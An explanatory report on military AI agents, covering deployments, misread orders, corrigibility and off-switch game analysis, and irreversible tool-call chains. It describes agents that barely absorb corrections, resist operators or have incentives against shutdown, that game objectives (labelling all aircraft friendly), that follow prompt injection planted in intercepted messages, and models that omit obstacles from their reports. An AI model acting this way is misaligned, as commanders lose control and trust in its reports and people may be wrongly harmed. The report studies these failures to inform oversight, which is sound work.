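# Governing military AI agents: how control fails and what the rules cover

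## What is a military AI agent, and where are armed forces using one?

A military AI agent is a computer program that takes an order in ordinary language, plans how to carry it out, and acts on the plan through other software, sensors or vehicles. Current agents usually run on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Unlike a chatbot, which answers and then waits, an agent keeps working. *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, an article by the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, gives the example of a trip to Italy. A chatbot might suggest the best time to visit, while an agent would book the flights, reserve the hotel and adjust the itinerary.

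Armed forces want agents because their sensors produce more data than analysts can read. Agents are hard to govern because an order in ordinary language leaves a lot unsaid, and the software fills the gaps, often many times, before a person sees the result. Diplomats have been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, well before language models could carry out such orders.

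The idea of a software agent is decades old. *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* (Rickli and Knappe, 2026) traces it to early planning programs, and rule-based agents took part in a large military simulation in 1997. Those programs could pursue only the goals that engineers had anticipated. Language models widened the range of goals, because a commander can now state a new one during an operation.

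"Agentic" AI has no generally accepted definition. Rickli and Knappe distinguish autonomy, the ability to act independently, from agency, which they treat as a matter of degree. A system has more agency if it pursues more complicated goals in more complicated surroundings, needs less help, and adapts better. A drone that holds its course after losing its radio link has some autonomy but very little agency. They say people still set the broad goals for all of today's systems, so using an agent is a form of delegation.

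### How an agent carries out an order

In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026), the philosopher Jovana Davidovic imagines a commander who suspects that one of several trucks is carrying a hostage and tells an agent, in plain words, to figure out which. After many intermediate steps, the agent finds that three cameras picked up a little blue, consistent with the hostage's clothing, and returns a probable answer with its reasoning.

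The agent first reads the order and other information the system supplies, such as the list of vehicles under surveillance and any standing limits on what the agent may do. The language model uses these to write an objective. This step, called goal interpretation, matters because the order is incomplete. The commander has not said how certain the agent must be, or whether a truck that left the convoy ten minutes ago still counts. The order could reasonably mean "find the most likely truck" or "rule out every truck but one", and these lead to different searches.

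The agent then plans to fetch the stored footage of each truck, look up the hostage's description, check intercepted calls, and get a fresh view of any truck the cameras missed. It makes its first tool call, which is a request that the model writes and ordinary software executes, such as a database query, a command to turn a camera, or a tasking message to a drone. The software returns the result as data, and the model compares it with the objective. If trees hide the third truck, the agent replans and may send another drone or settle for weaker evidence. The cycle repeats until the model judges that it has met the objective, an outside limit stops the agent, or the agent refers the matter to a human.

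Engineers use the term "scaffolding" for the software around the model. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) lists tools, memory and planning loops among the parts of scaffolding. Nichols adds that a commander who gives agents a mission must take responsibility for every authority and every risk, because an agent cannot be held accountable.

An agent's memory carries results from one pass of the loop to the next, and sometimes from one mission to the next. Davidovic imagines an agent with a record that tree shade once altered the apparent colour of an enemy vehicle. The next time, it might proceed at a lower confidence level or call for a different type of sensor. This is useful, but it also means the agent can behave differently in two situations that look identical to an observer, who will struggle to tell whether it had better information or made a mistake.

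The orchestration layer assigns subtasks, chooses tools and determines when to request human input. In older systems, engineers set the thresholds for such requests in advance. When a language model runs the layer, the model decides when to make them, and Davidovic argues that a written rule does not help much because the model still has to interpret it. For example, if the truck-finding agent is told to consult an officer before flying low over civilians, the model must first determine whether the people at the roadside are civilians. Her argument applies to rules that the model reads, but it is weaker for controls outside the model, such as a weapons interface that rejects any command without an officer's code.

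Larger jobs involve several agents. In an example Davidovic sketches, one agent reconciles conflicting sensor readings. A radar detects a truck moving at 45 miles per hour, a video tracker detects one moving at 38, and the agent concludes that both sensors are seeing the same vehicle. Rickli and Knappe describe chains in which each agent works from the previous agent's output and a further agent may supervise. If an agent in such a chain mistook two trucks for one, every later agent would repeat the error.

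Data fusion combines radar, video, intercepts and human reports into a single picture. It happens early in the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. A person may still approve the raid or strike at the end, but Davidovic argues that data fusion is often the main reason a force hit one target rather than another.

### Agents, autonomous weapons and decision support

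Public debate often conflates AI agents with autonomous weapon systems. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The definition doesn't require any particular kind of software, so a munition that circles above a road and attacks any vehicle matching a stored radar signature would qualify, even with no language model and no plan. According to Rickli and Knappe, most of the AI in weapons today is rules-based.

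A decision-support system gathers or ranks information or recommends actions, while a human makes the formal decision. The Pentagon's Project Maven began in 2017 as a simple decision-support system. Its image-recognition software scanned drone video and alerted analysts when an object of interest appeared.

"Agent" describes how software works, so an agent can fall into either category or neither. If the truck-finding agent gives an officer a ranked list, it is decision support. If it is also given a strike command and no longer needs approval, the same program becomes part of an autonomous weapon. An agent that drafts a report to Congress is neither. A change of permissions can move the software from one category to another, and such a change is much harder to see from outside than a new missile.

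A human is "in the loop" when the system waits for a person to start or approve an action, and "on the loop" when the system acts while a person watches and can intervene. The Pentagon drew on this distinction in a revision of its targeting doctrine, which it approved in April 2026 without an announcement. According to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, the document describes current practice as "human in the loop" and envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That is compatible with the document's plan for the future, since the official was describing the present, but how much the official's statement covers depends on which decisions count as "critical".

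The labels describe a single step better than a whole system. An officer who must approve the rescue raid is in the loop for the raid, but may at most be on the loop for the dozens of sensor commands that singled out the truck. Campaigners therefore ask for a stricter standard, meaningful human control, which requires human judgment, and not only human presence, to govern the use of force.

### What armed forces have fielded, tested and announced

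Vendors have an incentive to use the word "agent" loosely. Rickli and Knappe discuss "agent washing", the relabelling of ordinary chatbots as agents, and cite a 2025 estimate that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents did. Claims about agents in military programmes also call for caution.

The largest documented use is office work. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial language models, opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and Fortune (2026) reported that ChatGPT and Grok were later released for the military. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, estimated that perhaps 80,000 people in the whole department used AI before the platform existed (MeriTalk, *Pentagon Official*). The platform had 1.2 million users by April 2026 (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*, 2026) and 1.5 million by mid-June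 (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). In September, Stanley said up to 2 million people used it a week, and *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a slightly higher figure. The September figures count users in one week, while the earlier ones seem to count everyone who had ever logged in, so regular use has probably grown faster than these numbers suggest.

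Counts of agents on the platform are less consistent. A defence official said in April that staff had built 100,000 in two weeks. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told Congress in May that the platform had deployed over 60,000. By late June the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, claimed "hundreds of thousands". The first two numbers may differ because one counts agents built and the other counts agents deployed, but neither came with a definition. Officials describe mostly clerical uses, such as searching the legal code. Stanley also mentions agents that give real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict, where a wrong answer could matter much more.

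Cyber units also use agents. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, says that an agent his team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15 (MeriTalk, *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*). Army Cyber Command began building agents in April 2026 for roles such as exploitation analyst and data engineer, and now uses them to defend and attack networks. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that all of this work still has a human in the loop. He added that his staff revisit the question daily and weekly, and give an agent more independence as it proves reliable (MeriTalk, *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*, 2026).

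The main system fielded for targeting is Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026), Palantir integrates the system, and users can identify targets, weigh responses and track outcomes on one screen. Stanley told Congress that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in the war with Iran, and that Maven has more than 50,000 users. He said in one passage that targeting timelines fell "from days into seconds", and in another that the time to synchronise targeting in the region fell from weeks to hours. These two measures presumably cover different things, but he did not define either.

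Stanley did not name a language model when describing Maven to Congress. Rickli and Knappe, relying on press reports, write that the system integrates Anthropic's Claude, and that the model proposed hundreds of targets, with coordinates, in order of importance. If so, a language model has already been used in the kill chain, though not necessarily as an agent. A ranked list of targets is decision support, and a model can produce one without planning its own search or tasking its own sensors.

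The clearest official commitment to agents in targeting is Agent Network, which the Pentagon announced on 25 June 2026 as one of seven lead projects under its January 2026 AI strategy. Its agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders options within seconds. Palantir supplies the command-and-control foundation, and a smaller firm, Lumbra, supplies the orchestration technology. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that officials plan to start with decision-making and predictive targeting, and to offer agents over a common network so that units need not build their own. In the Department of War's release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials said that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". Stanley calls it "warfighting AI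 at operational scale" in the same release, but the rigorous testing promised there is described as still to come, so it is safest to describe the network only as announced.

Outside reaction was mixed. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) cites an argument by Vishal Sikka, a former executive of the software company SAP. A language model performs a limited number of operations for each token, the word or word-fragment that it processes. Sikka argues that a model will therefore make errors on any task that needs more computation than its tokens allow, however well engineers have trained it. An agent can pass a hard calculation to ordinary software, so the argument applies less to tool calls than to judgments the model makes unaided, such as which of two conflicting reports to believe. A Pentagon intelligence security official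 outside the programme welcomed the spread of agents but told Defense One that governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

Several other American projects are at earlier stages:

- Thunderforge is a prototype. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys from commercial technology firms, gave Scale AI a contract in March 2025 for agents that run wargames and refine plans.
- The same unit announced a $100 million prize in January 2026 for software that lets people direct autonomous vehicles "through plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities", in the wording that Davidovic quotes. She takes language-model agents to be the obvious way to build it and perhaps the only one, which is her inference and not a condition of the prize.
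- Swarm Forge, a programme for semi-autonomous drone swarms, is in testing.
- US European Command is developing what Stanley calls an "Agentic Warfighting" initiative.

Anduril says that Lattice, its battle-management platform, connects thousands of sensors and weapons, filters and ranks the data, recommends actions and sends tasks to vehicles. This description would fit a language-model agent, but it doesn't establish that Lattice has one at its core. Davidovic reports no public evidence that it does, although such a case would support her argument. She believes that Lattice fuses data through structured pipelines, and her descriptions of a Lattice-like agent are thought experiments.

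For programmes outside the United States, the survey by Rickli and Knappe supplies the following entries.

| Country | System or test | Status | Language-model agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Palantir's MetaConstellation, which maps probable Russian positions and sends coordinates to soldiers' tablets | Fielded | None described; decision support |
| Ukraine | Drones that complete an attack on their own from up to two kilometres away | Fielded; under 1% of drones had AI features in 2024 | None described |
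| Ukraine | Drone navigation software with a language model, for spoken goals such as entering a building | In development, by press accounts | Yes, if manufacturers succeed |
| China | University team generating 10,000 military scenarios in 48 seconds with the DeepSeek model | Research, by press accounts | Language model, but no sign of an agent loop |
| China | One operator controlling more than 200 drones | Tested, as the Chinese military confirmed in January 2026 | None described |
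| Russia | Lancet drones that hit Kyiv in March 2026, allegedly set up to search and strike without an operator link | Combat use, unconfirmed | None described |

The swarm entries attract the most attention but are the least relevant to agents. Rickli and Knappe write that people coordinated the drones in the mass attacks and tests so far, or the drones followed scripted routes. They know of no combat attack in which drones divided the targets among themselves.

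There is less evidence on whether Israel and the European members of NATO use agents. Rickli and Knappe count Israel's wars against Hamas and Hezbollah among those in which AI is increasingly prevalent, but this is evidence of military AI in general, not of agents. NATO and the European Union share a digital environment with US European Command to coordinate training and security assistance for Ukraine. Stanley describes it as a place to hold data and collaborate, and does not mention agents working in it.

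## How can an agent misread an order or fail to change course when corrected?

An agent can work as its engineers designed it and still do something its commander did not want. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) describes six ways people can lose control of military agents, three of which involve orders and corrections. In interpretive divergence, the agent interprets an order differently from how the commander meant it. In correction absorption, the agent accepts a correction but barely changes its behaviour. In belief resistance, the agent gives its own evidence more weight than what the operator tells it. Sahoo infers these failures from the design of agents and does not measure how often they occur.

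### How an order loses its meaning

Davidovic gives the example of an agent ordered to "maintain air superiority over sector 7". It might create subgoals for surveillance, threat identification and interception, and reorder them when a new radar track appears.

Suppose the commander gives this order to protect a helicopter evacuation that ends at dusk. She knows that airliners use a corridor along the edge of the sector and that her fighters must stay away from a nearby border. She mentions none of this, because everyone at the morning briefing heard it.

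| Step | What the agent adopts | What the commander had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Allow no hostile aircraft in sector 7 | Protect the helicopters until dusk |
| Surveillance | Spread every available drone across the sector | Keep some drones over the landing zone |
| Threat identification | Treat an unidentified aircraft as hostile until evidence shows otherwise | Expect airliners in the corridor |
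| Interception | Send fighters forward to meet threats early | Keep fighters away from the border |

Most of the error arises at the first step, which loses the order's purpose and end time. Each later choice is reasonable given the objective, so an officer who glances at the display may see an agent competently following its order. Even a correct first reading does not guarantee that later ones will be correct. Sahoo points out that an agent that reasons before every action can reinterpret the order each time. The agent's memory can also change how it reads the order. In another of Davidovic's examples, an agent treats a quiet area as more dangerous because a similar radar pattern once came before an ambush.

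An operator might first notice a misreading when the plan includes a step that the order does not explain, such as fighters moving towards the border. The operator can also ask the agent to restate its objective and say when the job will be finished. If the answer is "when no hostile aircraft remain", the agent has left out the dusk deadline. But the restatement is only more text from the same model, so the operator should compare it with the agent's first few actions. Sahoo proposes a similar test before deployment, in which evaluators infer the agent's interpretation from its actions and, where available, its written reasoning.

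### Ambiguity, loopholes and planted text

An agent can misread an order for several reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Sometimes the order is ambiguous. *Masked IRL* (2025), a paper on teaching robots, gives the example of a person who tells a robot "Stay away" without specifying from what. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that manage computer networks, observes that even experienced operators usually leave things out of their instructions. It recommends that the agent ask a few set questions and record the answers before proposing changes.

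*OrbitTAMP* (2026), a planning system for spacecraft rendezvous, limits the language model to translating a command into a structured form and tells it to leave blank any field the command does not settle. A form like this would have shown an empty "until when" field for the sector 7 order. It would have caught the problem with the airliners only if an engineer had included a field for civilian traffic. The tests also used commands generated from templates, and a hurried radio message would be harder to parse.

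These concerns now extend beyond the laboratory. *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command* (Freestone, 2026) notes that Palantir has supplied personnel in Ukraine with a mobile app that includes a language-model interface. An app that answers questions is less risky than an agent that acts, but both depend on how the model interprets ordinary sentences.

An agent can also satisfy the wording of an objective without doing what was intended. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment that used an evolutionary program to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a repeating signal. One design used tracks on the circuit board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own. Similarly, a military agent ordered to reduce the number of unidentified aircraft on a display to zero could label them all as friendly.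 The order would be clear to any officer, so a clarifying question would not help. The commander would have to check whether the labels were correct.

Finally, an enemy can plant an instruction in a document, web page or message that the agent will process, and the model may follow it as if it were an order. For example, an intercepted message might contain a planted instruction for any system reading it to extend sector 7 to the east. This attack, called prompt injection, works because a language model receives its orders, its standing limits and the results of its tool calls as one stream of text. Engineers can mark which part is which, but the model has no fully dependable way to separate text it should obey from text it should only read.

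False sensor data, such as a spoofed radar track, contains no instruction but gives the agent a false fact from which it may reason correctly. Sahoo treats both kinds of input as manipulation of the agent's context and stresses that the order is genuine in such cases. Verifying the commander's identity therefore offers no protection. A record that ties each step to its source would help more, because the operator could see that the new boundary came from an intercept and not from headquarters.

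### What a human subordinate would do differently

Armies have long dealt with incomplete orders through mission command, in which a leader specifies what to achieve and lets subordinates decide much of how to do it. The U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* describes it as an approach that "empowers subordinate decision making". Mission command depends on the commander's intent, which Australian doctrine defines as a "clear and concise expression of the operation's purpose, method and end state" (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026, *Meaningful Human Command*). Subordinates have a duty to use their initiative within that intent.

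A lieutenant given the sector 7 order would probably know about the evacuation. If the helicopters left early, she could release the fighters without waiting for a new order. If a chase led towards the border, she would call headquarters. A commander could give an agent much of the same information in writing, since the purpose and the deadline fit in one sentence. It is harder to supply the information that a commander doesn't think to write down, which human subordinates pick up from shared training and experience.

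Hepworth and colleagues include an assessment, drawn from a 2020 source, of which principles of mission command a machine can meet. The answers are "yes" for risk acceptance and competence, "yes and no" for intent, orders, initiative and shared understanding, and "no" for mutual trust. Some of the mixed answers may be out of date, because today's language models can use a written statement of purpose much more flexibly than earlier software could. The answer on mutual trust is probably less dated, because a commander can gain confidence in a machine from its record, but the machine does not trust the commander in return. An article in War on the Rocks suggests building trust by observing how agents perform when cut off from command. This would provide useful evidence, though mainly about situations like those tested.

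Hepworth and colleagues still prefer commanding machines through intent to supervising them constantly, partly because an enemy can disrupt the radio links that supervision needs. They accept that complex environments make misinterpretation more likely. A commander therefore has most reason to delegate where the agent is most likely to misread the order.

### When a correction changes little

An agent treats a correction as new input to its planning. It looks for a plan that satisfies the correction and still serves its objective, and the plan it finds most easily may be the old one with small changes.

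Sahoo illustrates this with an invented mission in which eight drones watch a contested river crossing. After 23 minutes, an adversary introduces false sensor data that suggests a high-value target nearby, and three drones accept it. Five minutes later, the commander tells all the drones to disregard the target. Two of the three comply fully. The third acknowledges the instruction but moves only 40% of its sensor time away from the area.

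An agent may acknowledge a correction but fail to change course. This failure is easy to miss, because an officer who reads "understood" will probably move on to the next problem. To detect it, the operator has to compare the agent's behaviour before and after the correction, including where its sensors point and which tools it calls. Sahoo proposes a running score for this comparison.

However, a small change does not prove that the agent absorbed the correction. A correction is also an order in ordinary language, and "disregard the target" could mean "do not report it" or "do not look at it". The operator can test for a misunderstanding by giving a more specific instruction, such as to point every sensor at the crossing. If the agent had only misunderstood, it should now comply.

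Sahoo links correction absorption to corrigibility, an older problem in AI safety. Soares and colleagues call an agent "corrigible" if it cooperates with outside correction. At a minimum, it must let people alter it or shut it down, avoid deceiving or manipulating them, and repair or report broken safety measures. It must also preserve people's ability to correct it when it creates new agents. If a lead drone assigns work to other drones, a stop order would have to reach all of them.

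Some researchers argue that agents are not corrigible by default. An agent can usually achieve more of its objective if it keeps running and its objective stays the same, so it has a reason to avoid correction even if nobody designed it to preserve itself.

Soares and colleagues study shutdown because it is a simple form of correction. They look for a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, that would meet five conditions:

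- The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent the press.
- It has no incentive to cause the press.
- It creates other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
- It otherwise pursues its normal task.

Suppose the designer rewards the agent for shutting down when someone presses its shutdown button. If the reward is too small, the agent gains by preventing the press, perhaps through deception. If it is too large, the agent gains by causing the press, and might do something harmful to make people press the button. In their simplest model, a carefully balanced reward removes both incentives, but they knew of no solution that met all five conditions. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents a proof that no single reward function can meet them all across a broad class of situations. It proposes separate safety rewards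 that always take priority over the task.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that uncertainty about what the human wants would give an agent a positive reason to leave its off switch working.

In the game, an agent wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action with value U to the human, which may be positive or negative. It has three options:

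- **Act now.** This is worth E[U], the average value of the action over all the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities.
- **Switch itself off.** This is worth 0.
- **Defer.** The agent proposes the action and waits for the human to allow it or press the switch. A rational human allows the action only if U is positive, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)].

An agent never does worse by deferring to a rational human, because she keeps the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with an outcome worth zero.

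Suppose an agent controlling an armed drone is considering a strike on a vehicle. The strike is worth +10 if the vehicle is a missile launcher and −20 if it is a bus. If the agent is 60% confident that it is a launcher, striking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, while deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The table compares this with 99% confidence.

| Confidence that it is a launcher | Act now | Switch off | Defer | Gain from deferring over the next best option |
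|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 0.2 |

The original game has no penalty for delay, but a real launcher might drive away while the agent waits. At 99% confidence, the agent does better to act at once if waiting would lower the payoff by more than 0.2. At 60% confidence, deferring is best unless waiting would lower the payoff by more than 6, in which case the agent does best to switch itself off.

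The game describes an ideal agent, not a language model. An ideal agent gives every outcome a value and always picks the option with the highest average value. Developers train language models to predict text and then to follow instructions, and a model may ignore a correction for reasons unrelated to expected value, such as a long record of earlier reasoning that points the other way. The game shows when an ideal agent would have a reason to override its operator, but tests are needed to find out whether a particular language model behaves similarly.

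### How false evidence removes the reason to defer

An agent in the off-switch game has little reason to defer once it is nearly certain, and an enemy can create that certainty with false evidence. Suppose the drone's agent starts out 60% confident that the vehicle is a launcher, which is odds of 3 to 2. It then receives three reports of a launcher, each four times as likely if the vehicle is a launcher as if it is a bus. If the agent treats the reports as independent, it multiplies the odds by four for each report and reaches 96 to 1, or about 99%.

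If all three reports repeat one reading from a single sensor, they should count only once. The odds are then 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%, and the gain from deferring is about 2.9 instead of 0.2. If the enemy faked the reading, it should count for nothing and the probability should stay at 60%. The enemy can therefore remove most of the agent's reason to wait without touching the off switch or the agent's instructions.

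Belief resistance occurs when the operator then tells the agent that the reading is false, but the agent weighs this against its other evidence and rejects it. In Sahoo's river mission, the drone that absorbed the correction was the one with the most corroborating evidence from the falsified source. The two failures can therefore occur together, with the agent changing little because it still rates the target as real.

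One sign of belief resistance is that the agent's reported confidence barely changes after the operator provides important new information. Sahoo also expects such an agent to ignore minor corrections before it resists major ones. An operator can test for this by sending a small, harmless correction, such as a slight change to a secondary sensor, and checking whether the agent carries it out.

An agent can also resist correction because it has evidence the human lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies a version of the game in which the human does not see everything the agent sees. Suppose the drone has a clear view of the launcher, but the officer has only a blurred image. She might sensibly stop the strike. The agent can predict this, so deferring would mean giving up a good strike. Garber and colleagues find that an agent playing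 optimally sometimes avoids shutdown in such games, even when the human is perfectly rational. Better communication never lowers the best result the pair can expect, but adding communication over a limited channel can make the agent defer less often.

*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which an agent that is uncertain about its goal will shut down when asked. One is that the agent knows what the human has observed. That condition fails if an officer acts on a secret source that the agent cannot access.

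### What changes when the human makes mistakes

So far, the human in the drone example has always judged the strike correctly. Suppose instead that she makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, whether the strike is good or bad. At 60% confidence, the value of deferring falls from 6 to 4.6, but deferring is still the best option and would remain so until her error rate reached about 43%. At 99% confidence, the value of deferring falls from 9.9 to about 8.9, which is worse than the 9.7 from acting at once. At that level of confidence, an error rate of about 2% is enough to remove the reason to defer.

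Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a subtler model, in which the human errs mostly when little is at stake. They assume the agent's uncertainty about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from deferring is then:

σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

π′ is the rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow the action as the action's value rises, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the agent's best guess. The first term is what the agent gains from her judgment, and the second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random. A confident agent has a small σ², so it gains little from her judgment. The paper's example of an unreliable human is a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car, who should not have access to an off switch.

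*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a compatible result: if the human is not fully rational, the agent will leave its off-switch working only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. But designers can't make agents as uncertain as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that a robot that is too uncertain will keep deferring to the human and be too inefficient to be useful.

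Uncertainty also helps only if the agent is uncertain about the right things. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that if programmers make errors in the agent's model of what is valuable, the agent can lose its incentive to follow shutdown commands. Carey argues for systems whose shutdown depends on weaker assumptions, such as one small, verified module working correctly. In a military system, such a module could cut off an agent's access to weapons regardless of what the agent had concluded about the target.

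### Should an agent obey every correction?

One response, proposed by Sahoo, is to require an agent to defer whenever the operator explicitly overrides its assessment, regardless of its own evidence, unless deferring would violate a hard-coded safety constraint.

An agent that obeys every correction also obeys mistaken ones, as well as those from an enemy who has taken over the operator's console. If the sensor data in the river mission had been genuine, but enemy deception had convinced the commander that it was false, an obedient agent would have stopped watching a real target. Sahoo acknowledges this problem and leaves it to separate monitoring, which is supposed to detect a compromised operator and escalate the matter.

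Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, argue against blind obedience. They prove, in a simplified setting, that the best robot infers a person's preferences from the person's orders and acts on them. On average it does at least as well as a robot that follows every order, and better if the person is not perfectly rational. The proof assumes that the robot has a correct model of the person. If the model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot obeys less than it should and can do worse than a blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest that robots should err on the side of obedience. They also suggest a way to detect a flawed model. A robot that uses one common method of estimating preferences should nearly always follow a person's first order, so if it would not, its model is probably missing something.

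The argument for leaning towards obedience is stronger in war, where the agent's model will often be missing something that the enemy is trying to hide. The type of correction matters as well. A mistaken order to hold fire often only loses an opportunity, while a mistaken order to strike can kill the wrong people, so armed forces could let any authenticated officer stop an agent but require a second approval for corrections that expand what it may do. Even under this rule, an air-defence agent that stands down on a mistaken order leaves the troops it was protecting exposed.

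## How can permitted steps add up to an outcome nobody authorised?

Small, permitted actions can add up to a result that nobody can undo, which Sahoo calls commitment irreversibility. This can happen even when an agent reads an order correctly and accepts every correction, and it can leave the commander with a choice she never meant to face. He also describes two related failures. In state divergence, the operator's understanding of what the agent is doing and believes is no longer accurate. In cascade severance, agents react to one another's odd behaviour until the group stops responding to its operator.

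### A chain of permitted tool calls

Suppose a commander on a disputed coast tells an agent to watch a fast boat that might be carrying missiles, and to have a response ready. The agent is allowed to move drones, share tracks (running records of an object's position and identity), change a missile battery's alert level and reserve munitions. Only the commander is allowed to order a strike.

| Time | Tool call | Effect | Can the commander undo it? |
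|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Retask a drone from a supply convoy to the boat | The convoy loses its lookout | Yes, the drone can be back in 15 minutes |
| 14:10 | Share the boat's track, marked "probably hostile", with allied ships | Two ships turn towards the boat | Partly; she can withdraw the label, but the ships have moved |
| 14:20 | Alert the missile battery | The crew switches on its radar, which the boat can detect | No, the boat's crew knows that someone may be about to fire |
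| 14:25 | Reserve a missile | Another unit has to plan without it | Yes, with one message |

At 14:30, the agent prompts the commander to decide whether to strike. Half an hour earlier, she could have kept watching quietly, hailed the boat by radio or sent a patrol vessel. Her options narrowed most at 14:20. The crew may now run or fire first, so she can no longer watch quietly, and every other choice has become more urgent. Reserving the missile is the easiest of the four calls to reverse, although it sounds the most warlike.

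The agent never exceeded its authority. The record will show that a human decided whether to strike, but it will show less clearly that the agent's earlier calls had shaped the decision.

Permitted steps can add up to an unauthorised outcome because each check covers one call, while the harm depends on the whole sequence. A rule that allows minor actions also allows a hundred of them, just as a company that caps each purchase at $100 but sets no monthly limit can still overspend. The calls also affect one another. Switching on the radar is more provocative when two warships have just turned towards the boat. A running total, such as the irreversibility budget that Sahoo proposes, therefore handles many small actions better than actions that are dangerous only in combination.

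Sahoo compares the problem to safe exploration, which means letting a machine learn by trial and error without doing serious damage. He notes that a tool-using agent has an open-ended set of actions, and nobody fixes their order in advance. An agent with only 20 tools could make ten calls in about ten trillion sequences, before counting the instructions it could give each tool. Evaluators can test only a tiny fraction of them.

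### When the operator's picture goes out of date

Suppose the commander last looked at the agent's plan at 14:00. At 14:22, the convoy reports suspicious boats nearby, and she orders the drone to return. She thinks she is recalling a borrowed lookout, but the battery now depends on the drone to follow the boat. If the agent obeys, the battery loses sight of a crew that knows it is a possible target. If the agent delays to find another sensor, it appears to be resisting a correction.

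The commander's order was reasonable given what she knew. Sahoo argues that when a human's understanding is outdated, their corrections no longer make sense in the agent's situation, so being "in the loop" gives them little real control.

More frequent reports would help if they were complete. According to OpenAI's safety document for its GPT-6.2 models, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. A report with such omissions could mislead an operator even if it was recent.

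The agent can also lose track of its instructions. On a long task, the history may outgrow what the model can process at once, so software compresses the older parts into a summary. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, explains that the summary may drop a safety constraint because the constraint doesn't come up in the task until the agent violates it. If the commander told the agent at dawn that flights over a fishing harbour were banned, the ban might be missing from its summary by the afternoon, but she would assume it still applied.

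A second model could check the full record, but this is only a partial remedy. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which tested models that review agents' work, found that these models miss factual errors and policy violations, especially small ones hidden in long texts. They also have trouble distinguishing useful exploration from wasted repetition.

### How errors compound

Longer missions give an agent more chances to make mistakes. If each step succeeds with probability p, and one uncorrected error ruins the mission, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ.

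| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

By the same formula, an agent that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing about 69 steps, while one that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of completing about 690. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues from this that modest gains in per-step accuracy can produce large gains on long tasks.

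The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects them. Neither assumption quite holds.

An agent's errors are not independent. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, describes how a flawed intermediate result feeds into later decisions and makes further errors more likely. Some missions are also harder than others. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes on the half of its missions that are familiar, and gets 98% of steps right on the other half. It still averages 99% per step, but it completes about 57% of 100-step missions, compared with 37% if every step on every mission had a 99% chance of success. All its failures occur on the unfamiliar missions, which are the kind an enemy will try to create.

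*The Horizon Gap* reaches a similar conclusion. It treats the independence of errors as a useful starting assumption, not an established law, and finds that runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong. Researchers can't yet reliably predict which.

Agents also correct some of their mistakes. *ReflectPO* (2026) ran a small model, Qwen3-8B, on two tests of multi-step tool use. The model made errors in 79% of runs on one test and 96% on the other. It recovered from about 19% of its faulty steps, and corrected every error in about 14% of the faulty runs. Larger models may recover more often. An agent with 99% accuracy per step that recovered from 19% of its errors would complete about 44% of 100-step missions. If it caught 90% of its errors in time, it would do as well as an agent with 99.9% accuracy per step that corrected none.

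An agent can recover only from mistakes it can still undo. A coding agent can rewrite a faulty file, but once the boat's crew has detected a radar, the agent on the coast can't reverse that.

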